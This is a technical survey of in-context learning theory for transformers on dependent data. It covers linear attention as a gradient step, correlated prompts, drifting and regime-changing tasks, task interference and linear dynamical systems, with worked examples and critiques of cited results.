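# In-context learning from dependent data: what theory has shown for sequences and causal structure

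## In-context learning and the independent-examples baseline

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, a language model will often continue with the right French word. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this ability widely known with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that they typically gave 10 to 100 worked examples. They described pretraining as an outer loop that sets the weights over many sequences, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within a single pass over one prompt. They left open whether the inner loop learns a task from scratch or recognises one from pretraining.

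Nobody can list the tasks that a web-sized corpus contains, so theorists study in-context learning by training small models on synthetic prompts, where the task is a hidden random rule that they chose. Most of the regression theory built this way assumes that the examples within a prompt are independent of one another. Successive words or sensor readings usually depend on one another, and the theory of dependent data grew by dropping the independence assumption in one setting after another.

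### Tokens, attention and MLP blocks

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one, which the model turns into a vector (a list of numbers). In regression problems, the tokens are already vectors.

Attention moves information between positions. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the model multiplies the vector at each position $s$ by three weight matrices to get a query $q_s$, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The dot product $q_t\cdot k_s$ scores how well position $s$ matches what position $t$ is looking for, and the output at $t$ is a weighted average of values:

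$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad a_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

This is softmax attention, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If those entries are independent with variance one, a dot product has variance $d_k$. Without dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, large scores would put nearly all the weight on one position and make the gradients tiny during training.

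Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalising sum:

$$o_t=c\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s,$$

with $c$ a constant, usually one over the prompt length. Suppose three positions have scaled scores 2, 0 and −1. Softmax attention weights them 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while linear attention uses 2, 0 and −1 as they stand. Linear weights can be negative, and one position's score has no effect on another's weight. The output is then a polynomial in the tokens, whose averages a theorist can work out by hand. That convenience is most of the reason why so much theory concerns linear attention and so little of practice does.

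The restriction $s\le t$ is the causal mask, which lets each position use only itself and earlier positions. Implementations set the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the resulting vector at position $t$ as the state of a sequential algorithm that has processed the prompt up to $t$.

The attention step is followed by an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that computes $W_2\max(0,W_1h+b_1)+b_2$ from the vector $h$ at each position separately. It can therefore transform the information at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. The model adds the output of each attention or MLP step to that step's input, and it stacks many such layers. Because attention scores alone contain no information about word order, a transformer also adds a vector encoding the position to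 each token's vector.

### Regression from a prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set up the problem that most later theory has kept. A prompt holds $n$ pairs and a query, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n),x$. Each input $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and its label is

$$y_i=w\cdot x_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, which their main experiment set to zero. The weight vector $w$ is the task. It stays the same throughout one prompt, the next prompt gets a fresh one, and the model never sees it directly. The inputs are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one distribution. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the squared error of the predicted labels over many such prompts.

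Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer with 9.5 million parameters on 20-dimensional inputs. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error after 20. The transformer could not have reached this accuracy by memorising tasks, because even the best match for a new prompt among the 32 million regression weight vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. The trained model therefore implements some general procedure for regression, though the error curve alone does not show which one.

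### One layer computes one gradient step

For a single layer of linear attention there is an exact answer. Put each pair into one token $(x_i,y_i)$ and the query into $(x,0)$, with a zero where the unknown label belongs. Choose key and query weights that ignore the labels, so that the score between example $i$ and the query is $x_i^\top\Gamma x$ for some $d\times d$ matrix $\Gamma$. Choose value weights that pass on only $y_i$. Scaled by $1/n$, the output in the query's label slot is

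$$\hat y=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i^\top\Gamma x.$$

Ordinary regression on the same pairs minimizes the loss $L(u)=\frac1{2n}\sum_i(u\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. At the first guess $u=0$, the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$. One gradient descent step from there, with a symmetric matrix $\Gamma$ in place of the usual step size, gives $u=\Gamma\,\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the prediction $u\cdot x$ is exactly $\hat y$. A matrix used this way is called a preconditioner, and it lets the step go further in some directions than in others. The layer computes this step from the prompt without changing its own weights.

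$\Gamma$ has to correct for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the inputs be (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their covariance, the average of $x_ix_i^\top$, is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so they vary more along the first axis. Let the hidden task be $w=(1,3)$ without noise, so that the labels are 5, −1, 1 and −5. The average of $y_ix_i$ is then (4, 3), which is $w$ with its first entry multiplied by 4, the variance of the first coordinate. For the query (1, 1) the true label is 4, but a plain gradient step with step size one predicts 7. No step size recovers $w$, because no multiple of (4, 3) equals (1, 3). Multiplying (4, 3) by the inverse covariance does recover $w$, because it divides each entry by the variance of that coordinate.

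In general, since $y_i\approx w\cdot x_i$, the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to $\Lambda w$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs. Recovering $w$ from $\Lambda w$ requires $\Gamma=\Lambda^{-1}$.

With a finite prompt the best $\Gamma$ differs a little from the inverse. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found it for noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs, and Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, gave the version with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and task entries of variance $\psi^2$:

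$$\Gamma^*=\Big(\tfrac{n+1}{n}\Lambda+\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{n}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. As $n$ grows, the extra terms vanish and $\Gamma^*$ tends to $\Lambda^{-1}$. The one-dimensional case shows where the extra terms come from. Without noise, the prediction is $\gamma Swx$, where $S$ is the average of the $x_i^2$, and the error is smallest when $\gamma$ equals the mean of $S$ divided by the mean of $S^2$. For Gaussian inputs of variance $\lambda$, this ratio is $1/(\lambda(1+2/n))$, slightly below $1/\lambda$. The prompt's sample covariance fluctuates around the true covariance, and shrinking the prediction towards zero reduces the resulting error.

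The table below compares the choices of $\Gamma$ for the four-example prompt above. The last two rows assume pretraining on noiseless Gaussian prompts with variances 4 and 1.

| $\Gamma$ | Estimate of $w=(1,3)$ | Prediction (true label 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (plain gradient step) | (4, 3) | 7 |
| Inverse covariance | (1, 3) | 4 |
| Best after pretraining on 100-example prompts | (0.98, 2.83) | 3.81 |
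| Best after pretraining on 4-example prompts | (0.64, 1.20) | 1.84 |

The last row implies that if the layer pretrained on four-example prompts later receives a prompt with a million examples, the average of $y_ix_i$ settles at (4, 3), but the prediction is still about 1.84. More generally, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by an amount of order $1/m+1/n^2$, where $m$ is the length of the test prompt and $n$ the length of the pretraining prompts. Lengthening the test prompt shrinks only the $1/m$ term.

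The prompt supplies information about $w$, while $\Gamma$ is stored in the weights and reflects the inputs seen in pretraining. If the input distribution changes, $\Gamma$ is wrong. For instance, if the variances in the example are swapped to 1 and 4 but $\Gamma$ remains the inverse of the old covariance, a long prompt leads to a prediction of 12.25 when the true value is 4. Zhang and colleagues proved that the layer fails under such shifts even when its pretraining prompts had varied covariances. In their experiments, large nonlinear transformers performed better under these shifts.

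Least squares avoids this problem by computing the covariance from the prompt and inverting it, which one linear layer cannot do. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that when labels are noisy and inputs have identity covariance, pretraining pushes the layer towards ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal in this setting, meaning it has the lowest expected error given the true distribution of tasks. The layer cannot match it exactly, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the layer can only compute a low-degree polynomial of the inputs. Because of this restriction, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression even when the labels come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule. Wu and colleagues nonetheless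 proved that the layer's average error is close to that of well-tuned ridge regression when test prompts are about as long as the pretraining ones.

The one-step result is an exact account of a very small model. None of this analysis describes the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues, which did far better than one of the baselines in their experiment, the plain average of $y_ix_i$. That average is the one-layer predictor with $\Gamma$ equal to the identity.

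### Four kinds of result

Theorems about in-context learning can prove different kinds of claims, and much of the disagreement over what transformers "provably" do comes from confusing these claims.

A representation result proves that some setting of the weights computes a given predictor. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) gave such a construction for the plain gradient step. Its evidence that training finds this construction was experimental. On ten-dimensional tasks with ten examples per prompt, a trained linear layer made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. Ahn et al. and Mahankali et al. proved that a layer that computes one gradient step minimises the population loss, which is the loss averaged over the whole distribution of prompts, but this doesn't establish whether training reaches that minimum.

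Training-dynamics results, which prove where gradient descent takes the weights, are harder because the prediction multiplies the value weights by the key-query weights. This makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent could in principle stall. Zhang and colleagues proved that it does not stall when it takes infinitely small steps on the population loss, starting from small weights in a particular balanced arrangement. Much less is known about deeper linear transformers. Ahn and colleagues showed that weights implementing one preconditioned gradient step per layer are a critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, but a critical point need not be a minimum.

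Both kinds of theorem usually assume unlimited pretraining data. A generalisation result bounds the error added by having only finitely many prompts. Wu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent on $T$ tasks, with one prompt each, and bounded the excess error mainly by an "effective dimension" divided by $T/\log T$. They describe the number of tasks needed as small and independent of the dimension. That is fair when a few directions carry most of the variance of the inputs. When all directions vary equally, the effective dimension is $d^2$, so the number of tasks needed does depend on the dimension. They also trained $\Gamma$ directly, which makes the problem convex, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to handle a non-convex one.

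A correct bound on the error can still be loose by a large factor. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) instead derives the exact error curve for this regression problem, in the limit where the dimension goes to infinity and the other quantities grow in fixed relation to it.

### What dependence changes

Dependence disturbs the independent baseline in at least three separate places, and the remedies have little in common.

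The mildest problem with dependent examples is redundancy. If neighbouring inputs are nearly equal, a hundred of them give a less accurate estimate of $w$ than a hundred independent ones. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* that a weakly correlated prompt behaves like a shorter i.i.d. prompt, provided the query is independent of the examples. The predictor keeps the same form but has fewer effective samples.

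The problem is worse when the distribution of the inputs depends on the task. In a series where each value is $w$ times the previous one plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, every label becomes the next input. The long-run variance of the inputs is $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, which is about $1.01\sigma^2$ for $w=0.1$ and $5.3\sigma^2$ for $w=0.9$. No fixed $\Gamma$ can be the inverse of both variances. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) proved in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* that for a broad class of single linear layers, the error on such series stays above a fixed level however long the series runs, whereas the corresponding error on i.i.d. regression can go to zero.

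The baseline hides the remaining difficulty by stacking $x_i$ and $y_i$ in one token, so the layer doesn't have to learn which label belongs to which input. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) puts inputs and labels in separate tokens, so the model must learn the pairing. The label at position $2k$ depends on the input at position $2k-1$, its parent. In a Markov chain of order one, the parent of each token is the token just before it. In general, a model has to learn from data which earlier positions matter before it can estimate how they matter in a given prompt. The one-step gradient result has no counterpart to learning which positions matter.

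### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers in this literature use "causal" in several almost unrelated senses. The causal mask prevents the computation at each position from using later positions. It doesn't depend on the order of words in the training data, so a transformer trained on shuffled words would have the same mask.

Nichani and colleagues use "causal structure" to mean a directed graph of statistical dependence. An arrow from position $j$ to position $i$ means that the generating process draws token $i$ from a distribution that depends on token $j$. Their arrows always point forward in the sequence, so token order determines each arrow's direction, and a learner only has to find which positions are linked. It can do this by observing sequences, without intervening on them.

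In statistics and the sciences, a causal claim usually describes what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because low air pressure causes both the drop in the reading and the storm. Observations of the needle and the weather alone are equally consistent with the needle causing storms. A model can therefore predict every sequence of readings as well as possible and still be wrong about what pushing the needle would do, unless it also has data from interventions or assumptions that rule out the needle as the cause.

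## Regression examples that are correlated in time or whose rule drifts

The one-step gradient result describes the best layer for unlimited pretraining data. Lu and colleagues (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025) derived the exact error on independent examples after a finite amount of pretraining. This error is a useful baseline for measuring how much dependence between examples worsens predictions, and the theory of correlated prompts starts from their formula.

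### The error curve for independent examples

The difficulty of the problem depends on four numbers: the input dimension $d$, the number of examples per prompt $n$, the number of pretraining prompts $N$, and the task diversity $k$ (the number of distinct tasks among those prompts). Lu and colleagues let all four go to infinity together, with $n$ and $k$ growing in proportion to $d$ and $N$ in proportion to $d^2$. Estimating a $d$-dimensional task takes about $d$ examples, covering the $d$ directions in which tasks vary takes about $d$ tasks, and the matrix $\Gamma$ has about $d^2$ entries to fit.

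Their layer is the one-step linear attention predictor plus a small term that depends on the squared labels. Its output is linear in its parameters, so pretraining on a fixed set of prompts amounts to ridge regression, and the trained weights have a closed form. The theory therefore concerns trained weights, meaning the weights that minimize the loss.

The full error formula is long. It simplifies when prompts are long, tasks are plentiful and the ridge penalty tends to zero. If the noiseless labels have variance one and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the error on new tasks becomes

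$$E=\begin{cases}1-\tau+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{1-\tau}&\text{if }\tau<1,\\[2ex]\dfrac{\sigma^2\tau}{\tau-1}&\text{if }\tau>1,\end{cases}\qquad\tau=\frac{N}{d^2}.$$

With $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, always answering zero gives an error of 1.01. The layer's error falls to 0.20 at 9,000 pretraining prompts, climbs back to 1.01 at 9,900 and diverges at 10,000. It is 0.11 with 11,000 prompts and 0.02 with 20,000. Statisticians call this shape double descent. At $N=d^2=10{,}000$ prompts, the layer has just enough parameters to fit every pretraining label exactly, including the noise, and the only exact fit usually has very large entries. A ridge penalty flattens the peak. Language models mostly see fresh data at each step instead of making many passes over a fixed set, and Lu and colleagues do not expect the peak to appear in that case.

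To find out whether the layer memorises its pretraining tasks, they compared its error on new tasks with its error on fresh prompts from the old ones. When prompts are long and numerous, the gap between the two errors tends to

$$\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\Big(1+\frac{c\,\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\Big)\quad\text{for }k<d,\qquad c=\frac{N}{nd},$$

and to zero for $k>d$. The factor $1-k/d$ has a simple reading. Fewer than $d$ task vectors span only $k$ of the $d$ directions, and $1-k/d$ is the share of directions about which pretraining provides no information. With half as many tasks as dimensions and little noise, the gap is about 0.5. For shorter prompts the transition is smoother, and at high diversity the gap shrinks in proportion to $d/k$.

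An ideal memoriser averages all $k$ pretraining tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt. This is optimal on prompts from those tasks but much worse than the linear layer on new ones. To do well on new tasks, the memoriser would need a number of pretraining tasks exponential in $d$, whereas the linear layer needs only a number proportional to $d$ because it cannot store a list of tasks in $\Gamma$.

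Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, and Lu and colleagues checked the curves against simulations, mostly at $d=100$. Their experiments with softmax attention and MLP blocks showed the same $d^2$ scaling and a similar transition.

### Correlated inputs shorten the prompt

Letey and colleagues keep this set-up but let the inputs depend on one another. The inputs at positions $a$ and $b$ have correlation $K_{ab}$ in every coordinate, so that $\mathbb E[x_ax_b^\top]=K_{ab}I/d$. The label noise stays independent, and so, for now, does the query. They derived the length of the independent prompt that would give the layer the same error, and call it the effective context length:

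$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\sigma^2}{\kappa+\sigma^2}\,n,\qquad \kappa=\frac1n\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2.$$

The quantity $\kappa$ is 1 for independent inputs and larger for any others with the same average variance. The full derivation uses random matrix theory, but a short calculation gives the same answer. To estimate $w$, the layer essentially uses only the average of $y_ix_i$ over the prompt. Chance correlations between different coordinates of the inputs add random error to this average with variance proportional to $\kappa/n$, and label noise adds $\sigma^2/n$. For independent inputs, the total would be $(1+\sigma^2)/n$. Setting $(\kappa+\sigma^2)/n$ equal to $(1+\sigma^2)/n_{\text{eff}}$ yields the formula.

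In their experiments the correlation decays exponentially with distance, $K_{ab}=e^{-|a-b|/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is the correlation length. They used $d=32$, $n=128$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$. For those values the formula gives:

| Correlation length $\xi$ | Correlation between neighbours | $\kappa$ | Effective context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0 | 1 | 128 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.31 | 98 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 2.15 | 60 |
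| 5 | 0.82 | 4.97 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.64 | 13 |

At correlation length 5, 128 examples are equivalent to 26 independent ones, fewer than the 32 unknown entries of $w$. Noisier labels reduce the relative loss. With $\sigma^2=1$, the same prompt is equivalent to 43 independent examples, because the label noise is independent across examples and still averages out at the same rate. The sign of the correlations does not matter because the formula squares them.

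It is a little surprising that one number suffices, because in classical regression on correlated samples the error typically depends on all the eigenvalues of $K$. The linear layer never inverts the prompt's own covariance matrix, which is probably why its error depends on $K$ only through that number.

The derivation covers the simplified linear layer with trained weights at the minimum of the loss, and it requires $\kappa$ to stay bounded as prompts grow. If the correlation length were a tenth of the prompt length, the effective length would stay at roughly ten for any prompt length. Letey and colleagues show that in this case the error may not settle at a predictable value. The last row of the table is close to that regime.

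### When the query resembles recent inputs

In a real series, the query usually continues the same sequence, so it resembles the latest inputs, which makes its label easier to predict. At correlation length 5, the query has a correlation of 0.82 with the last input. Multiplying the last label by 0.82 predicts the query's label without estimating $w$, with an expected error of about 0.35, compared with 1.01 for always predicting zero.

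Softmax attention is well suited to queries that resemble a few of the context examples. Query-key scores are highest for inputs similar to the query, and the exponential can give those inputs most of the total weight even when their scores are only moderately higher. In linear attention, more than a hundred other examples dilute the contribution of the few informative neighbours. In the experiments of Letey and colleagues, correlating the query with its context lowered the error modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. They call this widening gap between the two an architectural mismatch. A linear layer fits sequential data less well than results on independent examples suggest.

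They have an exact formula for the gain of the linear layer, which makes the least use of this kind of dependence, but no theory for the softmax layer.

### A task vector that drifts

In all of this, one task vector governs the whole prompt. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let it move. The inputs are independent again and the labels are noiseless, but each label $y_i=w_i\cdot x_i$ has its own task vector, which follows a first-order autoregression:

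$$w_i=\gamma w_{i-1}+e_i,\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

with fresh Gaussian noise $e_i$ at every step. The layer has to predict the query's label under $w_{n+1}$. Ordinary linear attention has no mechanism for preferring recent examples, so it gives the first example, whose rule may have little to do with the current one, as much influence as the last.

Gated linear attention can discount old examples because it keeps a running sum of value-key products and shrinks that sum by a gate before adding each new term. Recurrent architectures such as Mamba and RWKV are variants of this design. In *Gating is Weighting*, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025) showed that, with suitable parameters, such a layer can perform a weighted version of the one-step gradient update. The weight on example $i$ is the product of all the gates that come after it, so later tokens determine how much an earlier example counts.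 For prompts whose examples come from tasks related to the query's task to varying degrees, they also proved that, under mild conditions, the best combination of example weights and preconditioner is unique up to scaling.

Qin and colleagues simplify the gate to one constant, the forgetting factor $\lambda$. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda^{\,n+1-i}\,y_i\,x_i^\top\Gamma x,$$

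and $\lambda=1$ gives back ordinary linear attention. For any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, they proved that gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the population loss reaches a global minimum, from the same kind of balanced starting point that Zhang and colleagues used for a constant task. This is a training-dynamics result, and it comes with exact formulas for the training error and for the error on test prompts with a different length or drift.

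Choosing $\lambda$ involves a trade-off, because a small value leaves too few examples to estimate $w$ and a large one mixes in stale labels. Suppose that $d=10$, $n=100$ and $\gamma=0.95$, that the inputs have identity covariance, and that the drift noise is just large enough to keep the typical size of $w_i$ constant. The best ordinary linear layer then explains only 8% of the variance of the query's label, compared with 34% for $\lambda=0.9$ and 18% for $\lambda=0.5$. The best $\lambda$ is slightly below 0.9, and setting $\lambda=\gamma$ would explain 30%.

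All of these figures are low compared with the 90% that a predictor that knew $w_n$ exactly would explain. One gated layer beats one ungated layer on a drifting task but still tracks the drift poorly. Adding layers reduced the error further in the experiments, but no theory yet covers deeper gated models.

Qin and colleagues describe the mechanism as a learnable recency bias, but in their theorems $\lambda$ is a constant they choose, and in their experiments they try a range of values. Gradient descent trains only the remaining weights, so the proof does not show that a model would learn the right rate of forgetting.

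Their reported advantage for the gated layer over two classical tracking algorithms, least mean squares and recursive least squares, is also weaker than it looks. At $\gamma=0.95$ the classical algorithms had errors of 1.01 and 0.89, but the long-run variance of the labels was about 1.03, so these algorithms hardly improved on always predicting zero. They also kept the classical algorithms' settings the same for every drift rate, but searched over $\lambda$ for the gated layer.

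The other comparison replaced the softmax attention in GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with linear or gated linear attention. After fine-tuning, the gated version with $\lambda=0.9$ classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately. But what makes a review positive does not drift within a prompt, so the improvement may come from some other benefit of favouring recent examples.

### A rule that changes abruptly

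Old examples lose their value gradually when the rule drifts slowly, but an abrupt change may make them useless at once. A fixed forgetting factor then either reacts too slowly to the change or discards useful data while the rule is stable. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studies a prompt in which one task vector generates the labels up to an unknown position and an independent one generates the rest.

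The Bayes-optimal predictor considers every candidate position $c$ for the change. For each one it computes the ridge regression prediction $m_c$ from the examples after $c$ only, and it then averages:

$$\hat y=\sum_c\alpha_c\,m_c,$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the probability, given the prompt, that the change happened at $c$. When the two task vectors differ a lot relative to the noise, nearly all the probability soon moves to the true position, and the predictor in effect discards the old data.

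Dudley and colleagues proved that a causal transformer with softmax attention and MLP blocks can approximate this predictor as closely as desired. Their construction uses running totals, so one subtraction per candidate change point isolates the data after it. Suppose every input is 1 and the labels are 2, 2, 2, −1, −1. The running totals of $x_iy_i$ are 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4. If the change came after the third example, the later examples total 4 − 6 = −2 over two examples, which gives a slope of −1. If it came after the first, they total 4 − 2 = 2 over four examples, which gives a slope of 0.5.

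The first attention layer computes running averages, and an MLP multiplies them by the position to get totals. In the second layer, one attention head per candidate change point retrieves the total at that position, and an MLP does the subtractions. Further MLP blocks turn the results into predictions and probabilities. The second layer therefore needs one head if the change point is known, one head per position in the interval if the change point is only known to lie in an interval, and one head per earlier position if nothing is known about its location.

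This is a representation result with a generous setup. The input tokens already contain the products $x_ix_i^\top$, $x_iy_i$ and $y_i^2$, and the proof does not specify how wide the MLP blocks must be for a given accuracy. The proof sketch also mistakenly drops the likelihood of the examples before the candidate change point. It treats that likelihood as cancelling between candidates, but the likelihood depends on where the candidate lies. This looks easy to fix, because the total at the candidate's position contains what the model needs to compute the missing part.

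The proof does not show that training finds such weights, but the experiments suggest that it finds something equivalent. Dudley and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of 30 pairs, with a change between positions 10 and 20, and tested them with a change at position 12. A model given the exact position in advance, through its positional encoding, closely matched ridge regression on the correct segment. A model given only the interval closely tracked the Bayesian average. Right after the change, its error rose to almost ten times the level of a model with no information about the task, and it needed several more examples to recover. The variant with no explicit information did about as well, but it was trained only on changes between positions 10 and 20 and could have learned the interval from them, so the experiments did not test a model without any information about the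 timing.

In another variant, the new task vector was nearly the negative of the old one. The old examples were therefore still useful, because flipping the sign of the old rule gives approximately the new one. The trained transformer matched a Bayesian baseline that uses this relation, so it did more than the construction in the proof. Results were similar when the prompt was a trajectory of a linear dynamical system that switched partway through.

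Advance notice also helped on real data. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thai disease records from 1980 to 2021, without retraining it. Its error fell by about 25% on forecasts that spanned a change.

### Several tasks in one prompt

The transformers in those experiments had seen rule changes in pretraining. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse a model pretrained without them. Their prompt contains $T$ regression tasks in a row, each with $m$ examples and a query. The model is one layer of linear attention with a causal mask, and its $\Gamma$ is the optimum from training on prompts with a single task.

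Such a layer pools everything it has seen. When the inputs have identity covariance and all prompts are long, its estimate for task $t$ is the plain average of the task vectors so far, and its error tends to

$$\Big\|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t w_s-w_t\Big\|^2.$$

With fewer examples there is an additional variance term, which shrinks roughly like $1/m$. More examples per task cannot remove the term above. For two perpendicular task vectors of length one, the error on the second task tends to 0.5, half the error from predicting zero. If the tasks are similar, the earlier examples help on balance, because the variance falls and the average stays close to $w_t$.

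Li, Ding and Hu also measure forgetting. After the last task, they pose another query from an earlier task $t$ and take the expected squared difference between the new prediction and the one the layer made when task $t$ was current. For the first of two tasks with long prompts, forgetting is $\|w_2-w_1\|^2/4$, which is 0 for identical tasks, 0.5 for perpendicular tasks of length one and 1 for opposite ones. They write that similar later tasks amplify forgetting while perpendicular ones contribute little, but in this simple case their formula gives less forgetting for similar tasks than for perpendicular ones.

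The measure has two further problems. First, it counts every change of prediction as forgetting, even an improvement. For example, if three one-dimensional tasks have slopes 1, −1 and −1, the layer's estimate for the second task moves from 0 to −1/3. The new estimate is closer to the truth, but the measure still counts this as forgetting. Second, all queries come from the same distribution, so even an ideal predictor could not tell from the final query that it should return to an old task.

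The paper's conclusion that attention inevitably causes interference between tasks is too strong, because its theorem applies only to one linear layer whose weights suit single-task prompts. Trained gates or several softmax layers can avoid much of this interference, at least when pretraining includes changing rules.

Experiments show that interference also occurs in language models. Li, Ding and Hu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, $m$ examples of sentiment classification followed by $m$ examples of sorting news into four topics. With one example of each, accuracy on the news task was 58%, against 74% without the sentiment example. With 19 of each, accuracy was about the same with and without the sentiment examples (68% and 67%). The linear theory does not predict a full recovery, because its averaging error persists however many examples there are, so the language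 model must be doing something better than pooling.

Going back to the first task was harder. When the prompt ended with another sentiment question, accuracy dropped from 93% to 47% with one example of each task, and from 92% to 54% with 19. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%. *When Context Sticks* (2026), which studies such interference and calls it "context stickiness", cites an earlier experiment by Coleman and colleagues that involved no change of rule. They chose short stories for which the language model Vicuna-13B could answer every question correctly when shown one story at a time. With eight stories in a single prompt, its accuracy fell to about 75%.

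## Linear dynamical systems

In a correlated regression prompt, the inputs follow a process of their own and the hidden rule only produces the labels. In a dynamical system, the rule also produces the inputs. Each prompt is one trajectory

$$x_t=Wx_{t-1}+\xi_t,$$

where $x_t$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, $\xi_t$ is independent noise, and $W$ is a $d\times d$ matrix drawn anew for every prompt. The task is $W$, and the model has to predict the next state.

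### What one layer learns without noise

A linear attention layer can treat the trajectory as a regression problem if each token holds two neighbouring states, $(0,x_t,x_{t-1})$, with zeros where the prediction will go. The query is the current state. Each position offers the older of its two states as the key and the newer one as the value. The layer therefore compares the current state with every earlier state and adds up what came next, weighted by the match:

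$$\hat x_{t+1}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}x_{i+1}\,(x_i\cdot x_t).$$

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) show in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that this is exactly one gradient step, starting from $W=0$, on the least-squares loss $\frac12\sum_i\|x_{i+1}-Wx_i\|^2$. A mesa-optimiser, in their terms, is an optimisation procedure that a model learns in training and runs inside its forward pass. When they trained a single linear layer to predict the next state, its outputs matched such a step almost exactly, provided they also fitted the step size and the initial $W$.

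Transformers can learn to build the paired tokens themselves. The same group trained seven-layer softmax transformers on tokens that each held one state. After training, a linear readout of the first layer's output recovered the previous state almost perfectly, but not earlier ones. The first layer had learned to copy each state into the next token, which gives later layers the input-label pairs they need.

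*How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) and *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) work out what a single layer learns when there is no noise. Without noise, a matrix that shrinks or stretches the state makes the trajectory decay to zero or grow without bound, so both papers use only matrices that preserve length. They also assume that all the matrices share the same eigenvectors. In the basis of these eigenvectors, $W$ is diagonal, and each time step multiplies coordinate $j$ by a complex number $\lambda_j$ of modulus one, which rotates it in the complex plane.

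The starting state turns out to matter a great deal. A coordinate that starts at $x$ keeps the size $|x|$ forever. In a long prompt, the influence of the other coordinates averages out, and a gradient step averaged over the prompt estimates $\lambda_j$ as $\eta x^2\lambda_j$. That is correct only if $\eta=1/x^2$, but the layer has to use one $\eta$ for all prompts. Minimising the expected squared error $\mathbb E[x^2(\eta x^2-1)^2]$ gives

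$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]}{\mathbb E[x^6]}.$$

If the initial state is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, its fourth and sixth moments are $3\sigma^4$ and $15\sigma^6$, so $\eta=1/(5\sigma^2)$. The prediction is then the true value multiplied by $x^2/(5\sigma^2)$, a factor that averages $1/5$.

Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer converges to one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the starting state are i.i.d. with mean zero and finite moments. They analyzed training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the population loss, starting from weights in which only the two relevant blocks are non-zero, each a multiple of the identity. With a Gaussian starting state, the trained layer's predictions still average one fifth of the true value, however long the prompts are. This figure overstates the failure because it averages the ratio of prediction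 to truth over all starting states, while the squared loss depends mostly on large ones. Calculated from the same moments, the trained layer's squared error is 40% of the error from always predicting zero.

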